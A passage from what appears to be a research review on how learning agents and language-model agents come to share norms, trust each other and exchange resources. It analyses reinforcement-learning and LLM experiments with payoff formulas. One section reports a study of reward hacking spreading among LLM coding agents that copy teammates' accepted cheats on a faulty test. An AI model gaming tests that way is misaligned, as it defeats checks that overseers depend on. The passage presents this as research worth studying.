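The environment in these games supplied the public record of punishments and the colours that show what each agent has been doing. The designers built the motivation to punish as the group does into the agents. In an earlier version of the berry game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid looking like free riders, so the designers changed the colouring rule.

Köster's software rewarded agents each time they punished a rule-breaker. Vinitsky and colleagues built the reward into the agents themselves and left them to work out which behaviour to punish. This helps explain where a rule comes from, but not why a self-interested agent would enforce one.

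Agents can respond to violations with mild disapproval as well as punishment. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) simulated a pandemic among 100 learning agents, where healthy agents could force infected ones into quarantine or hint at disapproval, for example by acting coldly. With both reactions available, 99% of infected agents stayed at home, compared with 96% with quarantine alone and 61% with neither. However, the designers had written the rule against going out while infected into the simulation and had told agents to treat a hint as a possible future punishment. The experiment therefore measures compliance with a given rule and doesn't show how agents come to agree on one.

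### Rules without punishment

Agents can also infer a rule from what others avoid doing. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), agents learn this way in a world where no agent punishes another. The world has apple orchards, a river that needs cleaning, and plots of ground that the software marks as belonging to particular agents but does not protect. A learner starts with 68 possible rules and gives each a 5% chance of being in force. It assumes the other agents share a set of rules and follow them while pursuing their own interests.

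Suppose a learner sees an agent walk around an apple on a neighbour's plot, and that this detour is three times as likely if a rule protects the plot as if no rule does. A learner that starts with a 5% belief in the rule has odds of 1 to 19, and each detour it sees multiplies the odds by three. After six detours the odds are 729 to 19, a belief of about 97%. In the first experiment, learners obeyed a rule once their belief in it reached 95%.

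That experiment put a learner among three agents who followed five rules. Learners picked up most of the rules within 300 steps, while earlier reinforcement learners had needed millions. By the end, the learners in this experiment had accepted 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules they had accepted existed. Some concluded, for instance, that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The three agents kept the river cleaner than that, so these learners had never seen anyone move when it was dirtier.

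In another experiment, three learning agents began with no established rules. Each chose rules to follow at random, favoring those it believed in more strongly. When one agent followed a rule, the others took this as evidence that the rule existed and became more likely to follow it themselves. Across 13 runs, the agents converged on shared rules without any enforcement.

Some of these rules were useful, such as a duty to clean the river. Many were silly rules, including the fourth most common, a ban on moving while facing east. A rule against entering other agents' plots also made the top ten. The designers had drawn the plots and put this rule on the list, so the agents only had to select it, whereas in Perolat's orchard no clear boundaries were found.

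The designers gave the agents a built-in motive to obey. An agent lost 1 point, the value of an apple, when it broke a prohibition it believed in, even if no other agent minded. This penalty sustained useless rules as well as useful ones, because agents didn't consider whether a rule did any good. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that motivation matters less for machines, since designers can often build it in, but that sanctions become important when they can't.

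Agreement also depended on how often agents could see others follow a rule. In groups where newcomers replaced agents that died, a ban on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Newcomers did not reliably learn duties attached to a role, such as cleaning, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each role had only two agents, so a newcomer had only one other agent to learn from, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway through.

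### Language models settle on a letter

Language-model agents can reach agreement with much less information. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested four models, running each in groups of 24 copies. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their instructions did not mention a wider group. With three of the models, everyone was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 took longer.

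This involves only the coordination half of Hadfield and Weingast's problem. Agents have no temptation to cheat because none gains by using a different letter from its partner, so a convention of this kind needs no punishment beyond the points they lose when their letters differ.

The winning letter sometimes reflected a bias that emerged as agents interacted. Given only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents on their first move would not have revealed this bias.

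Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among language models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

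Critics objected that such results are equivalent to data leakage, meaning that the models may be reproducing material from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds by pointing to the collective bias and the tipping points. Having read about the game could well explain why models repeat whatever letter worked last time, but it less obviously explains a preference for M, since the standard theory treats all names alike. However, that preference varies from model to model, so it is probably a quirk of each model's training and only limited evidence about conventions in general.

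### Newcomers who learn from their own mistakes

Agreeing on a letter is easy partly because each agent sees its partner's choice and whether it matched. Working out an existing rule is much harder for language models, as Wynn and colleagues' newcomers showed. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated cafes, shops and other places with several scripted agents that were subject to a hidden, arbitrary norm. The 50 norms included forbidden zones, odd queue shapes and rules about who may sit where. Any agent that broke the norm immediately received a red X that everybody could see. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm, and then had to complete new tasks without breaking it.

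| Newcomer | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human figure covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best performance on each, so it shows that the tasks are solvable rather than how well people usually do. Comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol results is more informative, because it shows that the model could usually follow a norm it knew and that its main difficulty was discovering the norm.

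Models revised their beliefs mostly after breaking the norm themselves, less after seeing others break it, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another social group. The software sanctioned every violation, so one such move without a sanction was enough to refute the belief. But the model saw other agents make 173 of these moves without a sanction and kept the belief until it was sanctioned itself.

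Training a small model on related exercises raised its success rate on new norms from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. Human participants reported learning mainly by watching others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes. Agents that learn only from being punished themselves could still come to share a rule, but every newcomer would have to break it to learn it.

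### When an accepted cheat spreads

Language models learn quickly from other agents in at least one setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

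Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna all had the same written rule. Of those working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents may copy a teammate's accepted cheat because it shows that cheating is tolerated or because it gives them a working method. Some experiments come close to separating these explanations. Among lone agents who were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, but who saw no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had an empty record and no such message. Showing lone agents a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Permission therefore seems to matter more than method, though attributing the same code to an accepted teammate made no further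 difference.

Disapproval after the fact did not reliably stop agents from copying a cheat. A rejected cheat that stays in the record still shows other agents how to do it. When agents read a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised it, 68% still copied it, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too.

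Warnings from honest teammates worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they could see had no label, but 82% did when it was labelled as accepted. Seeing an accepted cheat also had less effect once a new agent took over. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen one cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had not. The 70% fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

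Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Within four rounds, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem, or 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so one cheating agent does not always lead others to cheat.

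Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. It followed the written rule whatever its teammates did, which is desirable here but would also make it slow to adopt a new convention that conflicted with its instructions.

### Habit, rule and motive

These experiments gave agents different grounds for agreement.

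| Study | Behaviour they could see | Reactions they could see | Reason to conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Colours showing recent work | Every use of the beam | Avoiding hits; a bonus for punishing with the group |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Every action | None | A built-in penalty for breaking a believed rule |
| Ashery and colleagues | Each partner's letter | Points won or lost | Points for matching |
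| Li and colleagues | Every action | A red X for each violation | A penalty for each violation |
| Vaid | Teammates' code | Labels and warnings, in some versions | None beyond instructions and training |

In every case, agents had to see at least some of what others did. They did not need to see how others reacted to those actions, since Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners agreed without this, but those learners often mistook a habit for a rule. If nobody ever walks on the grass, an observer can't tell whether the group forbids it or has no reason to go there. Seeing one person rebuked for walking there would settle the question if the observer learns from rebukes aimed at others, which current language models do poorly.

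When agents are rewarded for matching others, as in the letter game, they already have a reason to conform. When following a rule means giving up food or time, they need another reason. Vinitsky et al. and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan both built that reason into their agents, so neither experiment showed purely self-interested learners coming to uphold such a rule.

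## What lets agents learn to trust one another?

Two agents can cooperate without upholding any rule if each expects the other to return a favour, though the one that goes first has to trust its partner. Economists study this problem with the trust game, in which an investor decides whether to put money into a venture and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used a version where both decide at the same time. The investor's payoff comes first in each pair:

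| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Investor holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The trustee earns more by keeping everything, whatever the investor does. An investor that realises this will not invest, since investing would earn it 0 instead of 4. Both then get 4 when they could have had 10.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is both investor and trustee, because it risks a loss by cooperating and can exploit a partner that cooperates. The payoffs are usually written as T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. They are commonly set to 5, 3, 1 and 0, respectively.

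### How the threat of withdrawal can sustain trust

Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A player that keeps cooperating expects to earn

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

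R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. At that chance of another round, cooperating and defecting are each worth 6 points. If the chance is 80%, cooperating is worth 15 and defecting 9.

In the trust game, only the trustee needs this incentive, because an investor whose partner shares gains nothing by holding back. A trustee that keeps everything gains an extra 10 points now but loses 6 in each later round, so the chance of another round must be at least 10/16, or 62.5%, to make sharing worthwhile.

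Under this condition, a trusting outcome can be stable, but learners won't necessarily find it. Mutual defection is also stable, no matter how likely another round is, because if both players always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

### Meeting again is not enough

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained pairs of agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can in theory be sustained if agents value a reward in the next round at one third or more of the same reward now. These agents valued it at 99%, but both learned to defect every time.

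This is probably because an untrained partner does not retaliate. Against a partner that acts at random, defecting earns 2.5 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5, so each agent learns to defect before the other learns to respond to its actions. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1. An agent can discover that cooperating earns more only if its partner already rewards cooperation.

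Self-interested learners had the same trouble in Clean Up unless researchers modified them. Researchers can, for example, make the learners care what others think of them.

### Being recognised

The comparison of identifiable and anonymous groups in Clean Up first appeared in McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. It involved 120 people and two populations of 120 artificial agents, all playing in groups of five. People and agents played under slightly different settings, so the useful comparison in this table is between identifiable and anonymous groups.

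| | Steps spent cleaning | Group's points |
|---|---|---|
| People, identifiable | 396 | 1,227 |
| People, anonymous | 337 | 982 |
| Agents, identifiable | 422 | 604 |
| Agents, anonymous | 299 | 339 |

The anonymous human groups did 85% as much cleaning as the identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, so McKee and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the anonymous groups as failing to organise.

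The experiment also changed two things at once. In the identifiable condition, every player had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were the same colour, and players saw only their own bar. The improvement could have come from recognising individuals, from the public record, or from both. Players reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.8 when they were anonymous.

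The artificial agents needed a built-in version of this concern. If c is an agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average, its total reward was

r = apples − α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

The weight on doing less than the group's average (α) was about 2.7 on average, and the weight on doing more (β) was about 0.18, so doing less was about fifteen times as bad as doing more by the same amount. Anonymous agents had the same motive but received a very noisy record of who had cleaned.

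The penalty never adds reward, so agents could gain reward only by eating apples. After training, the penalty was small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues therefore interpret it as a nudge that leads the group to discover cleaning. They do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation for the human results, and they acknowledge that the agents were told from the start that cleaning was what counted.

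These agents lost reward for having a poor record whether or not the others treated them differently, so their incentive was closer to shame than to hope of a favour in return. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that they trusted each other because of their reputations.

Their turn-taking comes closer to trust. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents learned to take turns because there was an obvious cue. When a cleaner walks back to the orchard, apples will soon become scarce unless another agent replaces it. By contrast, five untrained agents would hardly ever keep to separate stretches of river by accident, so they had little chance to discover territories. On a scale from 0 to 1, identifiability raised the turn-taking score from 0.56 to 0.75 among the artificial agents, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 among people.

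### Choosing a partner

Anastassacos and colleagues got purely selfish learners to cooperate by changing the environment. At the start of each round, every agent saw what each of the others had done in its last game and chose one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. Agents chosen more often played more games, and since no outcome subtracted points, the extra games could raise their scores but never lower them.

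For about the first 2,500 episodes, almost every agent defected. The agents had not yet learned to choose partners well, so a record of cooperating brought no benefit. They then learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but mostly defected against them, so partner choice at first helped agents exploit cooperators.

After about 5,000 episodes, the victims started to retaliate and exploitation became less common. More agents adopted tit for tat, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most frequent outcome. About 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. Cooperation stabilised around episode 15,000. With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

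For part of the training, agents that cooperated unconditionally earned more than agents that played tit for tat. Agents could see only another agent's last action, not the reason for it, so they avoided those that had defected to punish a defector. Unconditional cooperators escaped this, and they still benefited because the retaliators discouraged defection. This is second-order free riding again, even though the agents had no separate action for punishing.

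The result also depended on how often agents tried random actions. With more exploration, they went through the same stages faster but cooperated less at the end. With too little, they failed to reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes.

By the end, these agents trusted one another in the sense used here, because an agent that cooperated risked getting 0 when it could have secured at least 1. But they learned to do this only after first using the same information to exploit cooperators, so the information by itself did not make them trusting. It helped because agents with bad records eventually lost business.

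### The value of being able to leave

In a simpler form of partner choice, an agent leaves a bad partner and takes whoever comes next. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses this mathematically. In its model, each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of cooperating. Cooperating takes c from the agent's payoff and adds b to its partner's. Learning makes whichever action led to more reward more likely.

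They proved that if agents always stay with their partner, or always switch, average behaviour moves towards complete defection from any starting mix. The outcome can be different under a rule called out-for-tat, in which a pair stays together only if both cooperated. When agents play two rounds before updating, the total advantage of cooperating is

b · Var(x) − 2c

Var(x) is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. The first term is the benefit of keeping a partner that has just cooperated, since that partner is likely to be more cooperative than a random replacement. The term 2c is what an agent gives up by cooperating in both rounds.

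Suppose half the population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance is 0.16, so if b is 20 and c is 1, the advantage is 3.2 − 2 = 1.2 and cooperation grows. If everyone cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and agents gain nothing by leaving because any new partner will be just like the old one. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed one quarter, so with two rounds b has to be more than eight times c. With longer episodes, the required ratio is lower.

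The opposite rule, under which a pair stays together only if both defected, surprisingly gives exactly the same advantage over two rounds. Under both rules, an agent's behaviour affects whom it meets next. Out-for-tat lets a cooperator keep a good partner, while the opposite rule leaves a defector stuck with a bad one.

The proof shows that, in this model, agents need more than training with many different partners that are also learning, which has been proposed as a way for them to learn to cooperate. No matter how varied the population is, it ends up defecting if agents always stay with their partners or always switch. Variety helps only when combined with a suitable rule for leaving, and even then the population does not become fully cooperative.

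However, an agent whose policy is a single number cannot react to what its partner just did, so it cannot retaliate even if the two stay together forever. The agents that Anastassacos and colleagues paired at random could react and still learned to defect, but they all used the same learning method and may have been quite similar. A better test would train an agent with partners that use different learning methods and remember different amounts.

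### Starting slowly

The option to leave can also help defectors. Grim trigger works because a defector loses all future cooperation, but a defector that can find a new partner avoids that loss. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies pairs that follow a planned sequence of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ.

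With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a plan to cooperate from the first round fails because a cheat can take 5, restart, and take 5 again. If the plan begins with one round of mutual defection, the cheat earns 1 and 5 alternately, which averages 3. Honest cooperation averages the same, but the cheat gets its larger payoffs sooner. With two opening rounds of defection, the cheat earns 1, 1, 5 repeatedly, an average of about 2.3, so a patient player does better to cooperate.

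Economists call these opening rounds a hazing period. They make a relationship slow to build and therefore worth keeping. The traders at Garbus and Pollack's campfire instead limited the risk by putting down only half a unit of food at a time.

Russell and colleagues then asked which plans would spread through a large population if agents copied the plans that earned more. Populations reached cooperation, but they tended to settle on longer hazing periods than the best stable plan requires, which wasted rounds. This happened because more starting mixes of plans lead to the longer periods.

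### Learning how to judge others

An agent meeting a stranger has no shared history with it, but may be able to find out how the stranger has treated others. Most simulations of reputation fix in advance what makes a reputation rise or fall. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents work out their own way of judging one another.

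Ten agents repeatedly met in random pairs. In the main game, an agent could give up 0.3 points so that its partner gained 0.5. Each agent gave every other agent a score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. Before a game, it combined its own scores with those of its neighbours in a fixed social network, a form of gossip. After the game, it adjusted its partner's score based on their last two encounters. Neural networks controlled both steps, and nothing specified that a high score should mean a good partner.

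Agents that learned in this way came to cooperate, while standard learners ended up defecting even in an easier version where the helper lost only 0.1 points. Removing gossip noticeably reduced cooperation, and removing direct experience prevented it. Without direct experience, the agents were passing on opinions unrelated to how anyone behaved.

The agents learned from their payoffs, but the training method also penalised an agent when its scores differed from its neighbours' average. Song and colleagues included this penalty to help a shared standard emerge, so some of the agreement was built in.

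The standard that emerged is hard to call trust. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and cooperate with those they had recently defected against. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs behaved in much the same way. Agents at the edges were more generous, but even they cooperated only some of the time after mutual cooperation. In human ideas of reputation, by contrast, a good record usually earns better treatment.

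Another experiment by Song and colleagues shows even more clearly that the agents were responding to incentives. It placed one learner among nine agents that followed fixed rules. Two always cooperated, two cooperated only with agents of high reputation, and five copied their partner's last move unless the partner had a poor reputation. The learner cooperated reliably with the agents whose rules took reputation into account. It cooperated slightly less with the two that always cooperated, because it could exploit them, but exploiting them fully would have damaged its reputation with the others.

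### When the starting point decides

*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied reputation in a much larger population of 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid. Each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by a fixed amount, and defecting lowered it. In each game, cooperating took b from the agent's payoff and added 1 + b to its neighbour's.

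When b was 0.42 or less, the whole population came to cooperate. At 0.47, some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80%, depending only on the random starting conditions. At higher values, everyone defected.

The reason lies in how the agents learned. Each agent's reward combined its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, and the neighbours' payoff counted for more when their reputations were high. If w is the neighbours' average reputation, between 0 and 1, cooperating changes an agent's immediate reward by

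−(1 − w)b + w(1 + b)/4

The division by 4 comes from averaging each neighbour's payoff over four games. With b at 0.47, the change is positive once w is above about 56%, so cooperation is a sacrifice only in disreputable neighbourhoods. Reputations start at an average of 50%, so small random differences can make an area become either reputable or disreputable.

Zhao and colleagues present reputation as information that shapes learning, not as a direct incentive. But the designers made neighbours' success part of each agent's reward, so the experiment shows how such concern for others might spread or collapse. It does not show selfish agents learning to trust.

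Cooperation appeared only when agents learned slowly and gave a lot of weight to future rewards. In some runs near the threshold, cooperation almost disappeared and then recovered after about 100,000 steps, so a researcher who stopped the simulation earlier would have recorded a failure.

### Four mechanisms for language models

Before language models play these games, they have already been trained on text about tit for tat, contracts and reputations. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, none newer than 2025, in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and two other social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points. With no help, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

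The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing another round together. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a partner's recent games. With mediation, a player could hand its decision to a third party whose plan everyone knew. With contracts, players could agree to pay each other depending on what they did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

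In this table, 0% means the group earned what it would if everyone defected, and 100% means it earned what it would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this result for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
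| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own games | 32% | – |
| Reputation, also showing its partners' earlier games | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The differences are surprising because Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be stable under all four mechanisms, as long as the chance of another round is high enough in those where players meet repeatedly. They also point out that it remains stable for everyone to defect under all four.

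The two most successful mechanisms, contracts and mediators, need the least trust because, like atomic exchange, they remove the risk of being exploited. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. Under a contract that makes any defector pay its partner 2 points, a lone defector earns 1 and its partner earns 2, so a player does better by cooperating whatever it expects the other to do. A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for the one that delegates if only one does, so that nobody can exploit a player that delegates.

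Repetition and reputation leave that risk in place, and it was under these mechanisms that the models' written reasoning often mentioned trust or influencing a partner. Even there, their most common reasons for a decision were self-interest and strategic calculation. Selection raised cooperation under repetition to 99%, which suggests that models able to sustain cooperation outcompeted those that could not. But selection reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism, so it favoured whatever behaviour the incentives rewarded. These results don't show whether a model would keep cooperating in a new setting.

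However, the models did not follow the theory closely. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90%. With these payoffs the threshold is 50%, so cooperation can be stable throughout that range. The models' behaviour hardly changed under repetition, but under reputation they cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect its reputation.

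Reputation may have worked poorly because the models could not tell what a record meant. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions under reputation. Reputation worked even less well when the models were shown a partner's earlier opponents, although this should have helped them distinguish justified retaliation from cheating, which Anastassacos's agents could not do. The models almost always defected against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

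## What do language-model agents need before they exchange and hold property?

The contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' games worked because the software collected every payment the players agreed to. In a more open world, a language-model agent can promise a loan and never make it, or win an election to an office with no powers. Its training text includes loans, thefts and elections, so it can talk about them convincingly whether or not anything changes hands. The untrained networks in Fruit Market had difficulty discovering how to swap at all. With language models, researchers have to show that the talk changes who holds what, or what an agent can do next.

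Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, checked their agents' messages against the system's records. They counted a loan only if one agent had mentioned a debt and energy was then returned within a day. They counted a promise of work only if it named the candidate making it, the recipient, the task and the election. An automatic search of the messages alone found 169 possible promises, but it included requests and hypothetical remarks, and the stricter rules gave a count of 54.

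### Six agents with an energy bill

Each of the 24 main worlds held six identical agents, running on either a GPT or a DeepSeek model, for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to the model, and it dropped out permanently if its energy reached zero. Each day brought three cybersecurity puzzles worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and solving them was the only way to create new energy. Agents could send messages, vote, stand for office and give each other energy. The software did not force them to tell the truth or repay debts.

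The central experiment used twelve of these worlds. Agents made about 23 calls a day, so they spent nearly 5 units a day and could last roughly eight days without outside income, but they lasted 11 days on average.

The agents made 86 transfers, worth 135 units. In 34 cases, the recipient could not have paid the next daily charge without the transfer. It covered the shortfall in 32 of these cases, and 30 recipients were still active after the charge. The records also confirmed 18 loans. Agents in two of the twelve worlds transferred nothing, although they had the same means of doing so.

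The software let energy pass between agents only when its holder chose to give it, so possession was secure from the start. The experiment therefore concerns what agents do with secure holdings rather than how they come to respect each other's holdings.

### One world without work

Zhang and Shang also ran a single world with no puzzles, in which elected leaders chose packs of resources for the group. The agents sent 83 messages, and their leaders made eight choices, but nobody transferred any energy. Zhang and Shang conclude that energy accounts, elections and a way to make transfers were not enough in this world without productive work.

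One world is weak evidence for that. Two of the twelve worlds with work also had no transfers, so even if work made no difference, a single world without it would have about a one in six chance of having no transfers.

A more basic problem with the world without work is that it had no shortage of energy. All six agents stopped because they hit a separate limit on model calls, and they still had energy left. Zhang and Shang mention this to show that the agents had something to give, but it also means that nobody needed it, because a gift of energy could not have kept any agent going.

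Shortage may well have been the reason language models gave each other energy in *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026). Five small models earned energy by answering exam questions and used some for every word they generated. A model that ran out could return only if another donated energy to it. When the researchers told the models to maximise the group's energy, one model spent 29% of its turns donating, and almost all donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out. When the researchers reduced the energy the larger models used per word, no model ran out or donated, even though work that earned energy was still available.

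Shortage and paid work together did not guarantee transfers either. When Hansen and colleagues told each model to maximise its own energy, no model donated in the main version, although the two largest models used up their energy in every run. Donating took a model's whole turn for the day, so a donor also gave up a chance to earn. A better test of Zhang and Shang's claim would be to run several worlds with no work and with handouts small enough to leave some agents short.

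### An allocator and a figurehead

The comparison of two kinds of elected leader rests on more evidence. In six of the twelve worlds, the election winner decided who got the day's puzzles. In the other six, agents campaigned and voted in the same way, but the winner had no power and the software assigned the puzzles at random.

To measure inequality, Zhang and Shang used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. They calculated it each day for the tasks assigned so far (G_A) and for current energy (G_E), and averaged the two over all T days:

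D = (1/T) Σₜ [½G_A(t) + ½G_E(t)]

Giving the leader real power raised D by 0.085 overall, with increases of 0.122 in the GPT worlds and 0.047 in the DeepSeek worlds. Each model family had six worlds, three of them with a powerful leader, so there are 400 ways to assign the labels. Ten of these give a difference at least this large in either direction, so p = 0.025. Zhang and Shang had set 0.025 as the limit in advance, so the result only just passed.

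Nearly all of the increase in inequality came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for tasks. Agents that had dropped out counted as having zero energy, so part of the rise may reflect agents dropping out rather than inequality among the survivors. Allocators assigned themselves more work, but worlds with an allocator had 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

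The agents seem to have noticed whether the elected role had power. They made ten checkable promises of work in worlds with an allocator and none in worlds with a figurehead. In three cases, an agent voted for a candidate and then received the work the candidate had promised in return.

In one such deal, an agent promised another a puzzle in exchange for its vote, won, and then gave all three puzzles to others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Across all 24 worlds, agents kept 15 of the 54 promises and clearly broke two. The other 37 were never clearly tested, for example because the candidate lost.

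### Changing the words or the costs

The remaining twelve worlds tested three changes, four worlds for each. Zhang and Shang compared these worlds with four allocator worlds that had the same starting conditions. Here, a rescue is a transfer that let an agent pay its next daily charge and carry on.

| Change | Transfers | Rescues | Loans | Promises of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
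| No instruction to survive | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Neutral symbols for political terms | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Energy only symbolic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

In the last version, agents could still see and transfer energy, but running out had no effect, and transfers almost disappeared. If agents had been lending and giving only because the setting resembled stories about lending and giving, the transfers should have continued, since everything that suggested such a story was still there. This is the study's best evidence that the agents were responding to consequences.

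The agents still competed for the puzzles, with 89 contested elections. Zhang and Shang interpret this as a shift from sustaining one another to controlling scarce work. But solving a puzzle no longer earned an agent anything it could use. Models trained to complete tasks may seek them out whatever the reward, or may campaign because candidates do so in the text they learned from.

Each of these effects comes mainly from one model family. The two GPT worlds account for 39 of the 40 lost transfers, and the two DeepSeek worlds account for all the extra promises.

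Zhang and Shang also conclude that wording cannot replace real constraints, because transfers and rescues were about as common without the instruction to survive or the political terms. But loans fell from twelve to one under both changes of wording, almost as far as when energy became symbolic. All twelve original loans were in the two GPT worlds, and one unusually busy group of lenders could have made most of them. Either wording affects lending, or lending varies too much between worlds to tell from only four.

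*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that cooperation and norms exist only among parties that could gain by acting against the group, and calls language-model agents "disinterested". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that experimenters often give agents an interest by telling them to maximise their points, so the results do not show what the models would care about unprompted. Zhang and Shang's agents kept rescuing each other without the instruction to survive, so real consequences were apparently enough for them. The models in the Energy Society, however, behaved very differently depending on the goal they were given.

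### A ruler written into the rules

Unlike in either of those worlds, agents in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) could rob one another. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each had 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or donate. The victim of a robbery could resist, with a chance of winning that depended on the two agents' strengths, or concede and make the robber its permanent superior.

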